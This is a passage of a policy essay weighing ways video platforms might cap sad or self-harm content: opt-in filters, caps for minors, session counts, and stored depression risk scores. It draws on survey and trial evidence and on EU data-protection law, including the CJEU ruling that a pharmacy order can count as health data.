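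If watch time is poor evidence that someone wants sad videos, it is also poor evidence that they want football videos, which nobody proposes to cap. The reply alone therefore doesn't justify treating sad videos differently. The better argument is that mistakes about sad videos may do more harm. That depends on the evidence of harm, which is much stronger for graphic self-harm content than for videos about divorce.

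Philosophers have approached the same dispute by asking what makes influence fair. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that the usual concept of manipulation fits feeds badly because it requires a manipulative intention or attitude, which often nobody has. He bases his objection on autonomy instead. This weakens a platform's defence that it never meant to fill anyone's feed with sadness, and by the same logic, good intentions don't excuse secretly capping such content.

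*Epistemic Paternalism and Social Media*, a chapter on how algorithms affect what people know and believe, argues that some paternalistic measures are compatible with freedom and autonomy, and that autonomy even demands them. The argument extends most easily to limits on sad videos that the viewer would endorse after thinking about it. The simplest way to find out whether the divorced woman would endorse such a limit is to ask her.

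### Age, defaults and disclosure

Limits on children need less justification, because parents and the law already restrict what children can buy, watch and sign. Exposure also appears to start early. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* (Marchant, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,294 people in the United Kingdom, 95% of whom had a history of self-harm, and found that about 86% had first seen self-harm content on social media before they were 15.

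But a 17-year-old may rely on videos about depression for the same reasons as an adult, and may have fewer other places to turn. If lifting the limit requires a parent's approval, a teenager also has to reveal what they want to watch, perhaps before they are ready to talk about it.

For adults, whether they can switch the limit off matters more than whether it starts on. A default that takes two taps to change restricts the divorced woman very little, provided she knows about it, but a cap she can't lift is compulsion, even if it works well. The privacy group EPIC proposes a stricter default, a feed based only on expressed preferences, but adults could opt in to designs that use more of their data.

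Both kinds of limit are easier to defend if the platform discloses them. It could publish the cap and show a short note when the cap applies, with a link to change it.

The wording would matter, though, because "You seem to be struggling" is a judgement about the viewer, whereas "We're spacing out videos about breakups" only describes the feed. Marchant and colleagues asked about a related message that some platforms send when someone reports a post out of concern for its author. About 66% of respondents thought it was helpful, but 51% thought it could make someone feel isolated or lonely.

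Instead of setting limits, a platform could put warnings on individual posts and leave the choice to the viewer. However, 91% of the people Marchant and colleagues surveyed said they would be likely or very likely to open a post that a platform had blurred or covered with a warning. When the warning mentioned self-harm specifically, 35% said it would make them less likely to look and 37% said more likely. Warnings therefore don't seem to offer this group much protection.

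### What peer support offers

In *Digital mental health and hidden support*, Martínez-Pastor, Blanco-Ruiz and Feijóo (2025) studied 400 TikTok posts that referred to self-harm without suicidal intent. They found 102 through hashtags and 298 in the feed of a simulated account, which they had trained for 90 days by liking and saving such posts.

Many posts expressed emotional pain without endorsing or condemning self-harm, and people often replied with sympathy and experiences of their own. The researchers describe a loose community that gives its members a sense of belonging but can also make self-harm seem normal. The two are hard to separate:

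- 12.5% of posts discussed stopping, usually as a hope or a continuing effort
- 10.9% said that self-harm had made the person feel better
- 2.5% actively encouraged people to avoid it
- 1.3% explicitly mentioned seeking help

Removing all 400 posts would remove about 50 that discussed stopping and about 44 that presented self-harm as helpful, though some posts may have done both. The percentages don't describe TikTok in general, because Martínez-Pastor and colleagues chose the posts for their subject. They also didn't interview anyone, so they can't say whether the sympathy helped.

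In *Young Australian Women's Views on Peer Support for Self-Harm*, 27 women with experience of self-harm said that peers could reduce shame and isolation and encourage people to seek help. They also said that supporting others could become a burden, and that unmoderated online spaces could glamorise self-harm or make it competitive. One person interviewed for the UK study said that running a recovery account had made them feel less alone, but had also kept mental illness at the centre of their identity and made them competitive. Brown (2025) raises a similar concern in *Recommended Selves*, arguing that recommender systems can influence who people are as well as what they do.

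The UK survey also gives strong reasons for limits. About three-quarters of respondents with a history of self-harm said that seeing such content online had led them to harm themselves more severely. Among all respondents, about 35% said that seeing or sharing it worsened their mood, 53% said the effect depended on how they felt at the time, and only 1.5% said it improved their mood. The sample was self-selected, under 5% were men or boys, and people can misjudge what caused their behaviour. But the respondents are largely the people that peer-support communities are meant to help, so their reports of harm deserve weight.

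### Recovery stories and the people who post them

Randomised trials show that some stories of coping help. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) combined six trials in which people with some vulnerability to suicide saw either a personal story of getting through a suicidal crisis or something unrelated. Those who saw the story had slightly fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards, by 0.22 standard deviations. At that difference, a random person from the story group would have a lower score than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time. The trials followed people for four weeks at most, and the review found no clear effect on willingness to seek help.

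*Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents* (Braun, Till and colleagues, 2021) tested a video made by teenagers for teenagers. The trial randomly assigned 299 people aged 14 to 19 to watch one of two videos, each about four or five minutes long. In one, a 17-year-old boy described how he had come through a suicidal crisis with the help of a teacher, friends and professionals. In the other, the same boy talked about healthy living.

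Straight after watching, the first group scored 0.09 points lower on a six-point measure of suicidal thinking. After four weeks, the difference between the groups was still 0.09 points, but the estimate was less precise and no longer statistically significant. The paper reports that this small benefit was not maintained, but the trial was too small to tell whether it lasted.

These stories were much more carefully made than most recovery videos in a feed. Experts in suicide prevention had picked the teenagers' video from seven candidates. *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) reports a test of posts from a fictitious influencer, which is closer to everyday viewing, but the researchers modelled the posts on the account of an experienced public speaker. A typical recovery video might help less, or include details that do harm. The trials make a good case for exempting a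 checked library of such videos from any cap, but not for exempting everything with a recovery hashtag.

Wrongly limiting a recovery video also affects the person who posted it. In Marchant and colleagues' survey, 21% said that a platform had censored or removed a post of theirs about recovery, awareness or positive mental health, compared with 12% who said this had happened to them because of self-harm content. Of those who had lost a post about recovery or awareness, 87% described the experience as harmful or extremely harmful, as did 90% of those whose posts were removed or censored because healed scars were visible.

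Some of these people may have described a post as "recovery" when a moderator reasonably saw it as harmful. The answers also date from 2022, and removal is a harsher measure than spacing videos out. But a cap can still shrink creators' audiences considerably. If it cuts a viewer's videos on a theme from 18 to 4, the creators of those videos together appear 78% less often in that viewer's feed. Those whose videos hold attention less well could disappear from it entirely.

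Creators might never find out that a platform is limiting recommendations of their videos. The EU's Digital Services Act generally requires platforms to give reasons when they demote a post for breaking the law or their own rules, but this duty may not apply to a cap on videos that break no rule. A platform could still tell creators which theme it has assigned to a video and let them challenge the label.

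Platforms could also hide a post from everyone except the person who wrote it, an option that about 85% of respondents wanted. People could then keep their posts as a diary without exposing others to them.

### When an inference becomes health data

A platform that protects people by estimating who is depressed creates a sensitive record about each of them. In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing "special categories" of personal data, including data about health, unless an exception applies. The most obvious exception for a video platform is explicit consent. Legislators could also authorise the processing for reasons of substantial public interest, with safeguards.

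Data can count as health data even if it doesn't come from a doctor. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. The *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (CJEU, 2024) held that a customer's order is health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription, because someone can deduce information about health from it. This applies even if the deduction is only probable or the medicine may be for someone else. The full judgment (CJEU, 2024) also cites an earlier ruling that the special categories of personal data must be interpreted broadly.

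The pharmacy case didn't concern video feeds, but the reasoning extends to them fairly naturally:

- A label such as "probably depressed" almost certainly counts as health data, even if it is wrong. A mother who watches videos about self-harm because she is worried about her son would probably have the same protection as the customer who buys medicine for a relative.
- A count of sad videos is less clear. People usually buy a medicine because someone is ill, but they watch breakup videos for many reasons.
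- The watch history itself may already qualify. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*, a law firm's summary, describes a case against Meta in which the Court considered data from people's visits to websites and apps, including health-related ones. The test was whether the data could reveal sensitive information, even indirectly.

Explicit consent would be awkward to obtain. The platform would have to ask something like "May we estimate whether you are depressed?" and accept a refusal. People who feel watched or ashamed might be especially likely to refuse. The system would then protect only those who agreed, which removes much of the reason to infer risk rather than offer a filter.

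The rules may change, because in October 2026 EU governments agreed a negotiating position on a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data but allow some use of sensitive data to train AI models, with safeguards. That might make it easier to build a depression detector, but it wouldn't necessarily allow anyone to use one on viewers. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position.

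### What else the record could be used for

A record made for safety can also be useful for selling things. In 2023, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission accused BetterHelp, an online counselling company, of promising to keep people's answers to a mental-health questionnaire private, then sharing information about them with Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising, without admitting wrongdoing.

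That case shows that data people gave to get help can reach advertisers despite a promise of privacy, though no video platform was accused of selling depression scores. A platform that sells its own advertising could use such a score without sending it to another company. EU law provides some protection against such reuse. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-21/23, Lindenapotheke*, a lawyer's page on the pharmacy case, also notes a ruling against Meta that requires a time limit on social networks' use of personal data for advertising.

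Defenders of risk detection may reply that a score adds no privacy risk because platforms already hold the watch history. They are partly right. Anyone with the history can look for signs of depression in it, and modern AI makes that easy. A leaked history could also be more embarrassing than a leaked score.

A score would still make misuse easier. Someone who watches 90 videos a day builds up a viewing history of about 33,000 entries a year, many of them ambiguous. A score reduces them to one number that an employee, an advertiser or a court can search for without seeing the reasons behind it. If the platform trained its model on people's answers about their symptoms, the score would also contain information that the history alone does not. And a mistaken score could affect someone again with each new use. Platforms already hold so much data, which seems a better reason to delete old viewing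 records than to add conclusions about health to them.

### The data cost of protecting only children

If a cap applies only to children, adults can still watch what they like, but the platform has to know who the adults are. A 50-year-old may have to provide a document, a face scan or other evidence of age to avoid a limit meant for 15-year-olds. Estimating age from behaviour removes the need for a document but requires more analysis of what people do.

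EPIC accepts that platforms sometimes need to treat children differently. It supports age checks that collect as little data as possible and delete it promptly. Meta's settlement with the US states also requires data minimisation and strong data security for its age checks. These safeguards reduce the privacy risk, though nobody yet knows how well they will work in practice. An age check needs to keep only "over 18" or "under 18", which is much less revealing than a risk score.

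### Comparing the designs

The table compares six ways to reduce repeated sad or self-harm content. All except some word filters need software that labels videos by theme. That software can miss coded language and misclassify recovery stories, and so can word filters.

| Design | Data about the viewer | Who decides | Who is missed | Who is wrongly limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap for everyone | The last few videos shown | Platform or regulator | People whom even a few such videos harm | Adults who want more of them |
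| Cap for minors | The same, plus everyone's age group | Platform, regulator or parent | Adults, and children who pass as adults | Teenagers who rely on peer support, and adults mistaken for children |
| Session-only count | A running count, deleted after each visit | Platform, unless viewers can change the limit | People who see a few videos on each of many visits | People who watch a lot on one theme for comfort or work |
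| Inference on the device | Viewing behaviour and a risk estimate, kept on the phone | Platform, unless viewers can switch it off | People at risk whose viewing looks ordinary | Therapists, worried parents and others flagged by mistake |
| Opt-in filter | The themes or words a viewer has chosen | Viewer | People who don't know about it or don't want it when they feel low | Viewers whose filter also blocks videos they would value |
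| Stored risk score | Months of viewing, and symptom data from some people to train the model | Platform | People at risk whose viewing looks ordinary | People flagged by mistake, for as long as the score lasts |

The cap for everyone and the session-only count reduce the privacy problem, because neither requires inferring anything about anyone's health. A cap of one in any ten videos requires storing only the previous nine. The session-only count requires a slightly longer record but interferes less, because it has no effect until someone has seen many videos on one theme. Both still restrict people who want sad videos, unless adults can lift the limit.

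Estimating a user's risk on their phone mainly moves the privacy problem. The platform could send the phone 65 candidate videos instead of 40 and let the phone select which to show, so the risk estimate would never need to leave the phone. But if the phone reports which videos it showed, as recommender systems normally require, the platform might work out the estimate from the videos left out. A partner or parent with access to the phone might also find the estimate.

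The cap for minors avoids restricting adults but requires an age check for everyone. The opt-in filter overrides nobody's choices, but it leaves users to set it up, and they may have little energy for that. The stored risk score leaves most viewers' feeds alone, but it creates the most sensitive record of these options and restricts what some people see because of a mistaken judgement about their health.

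Combining measures could reduce the conflict further. The session-only count could be on by default, with a published limit that adults can change. Searches and followed accounts could be exempt, so the limit affects only videos the viewer didn't ask for. The divorced woman could still follow people who talk about divorce, although new creators would find it harder to reach her.

A person might lift the limit at two in the morning and regret it the next day. The platform could let people choose in advance, while feeling well, to have any change take effect only after 24 hours. Their earlier and later wishes could still conflict, since someone at two in the morning may have a good reason for wanting company, but the platform wouldn't be deciding which wish counts.
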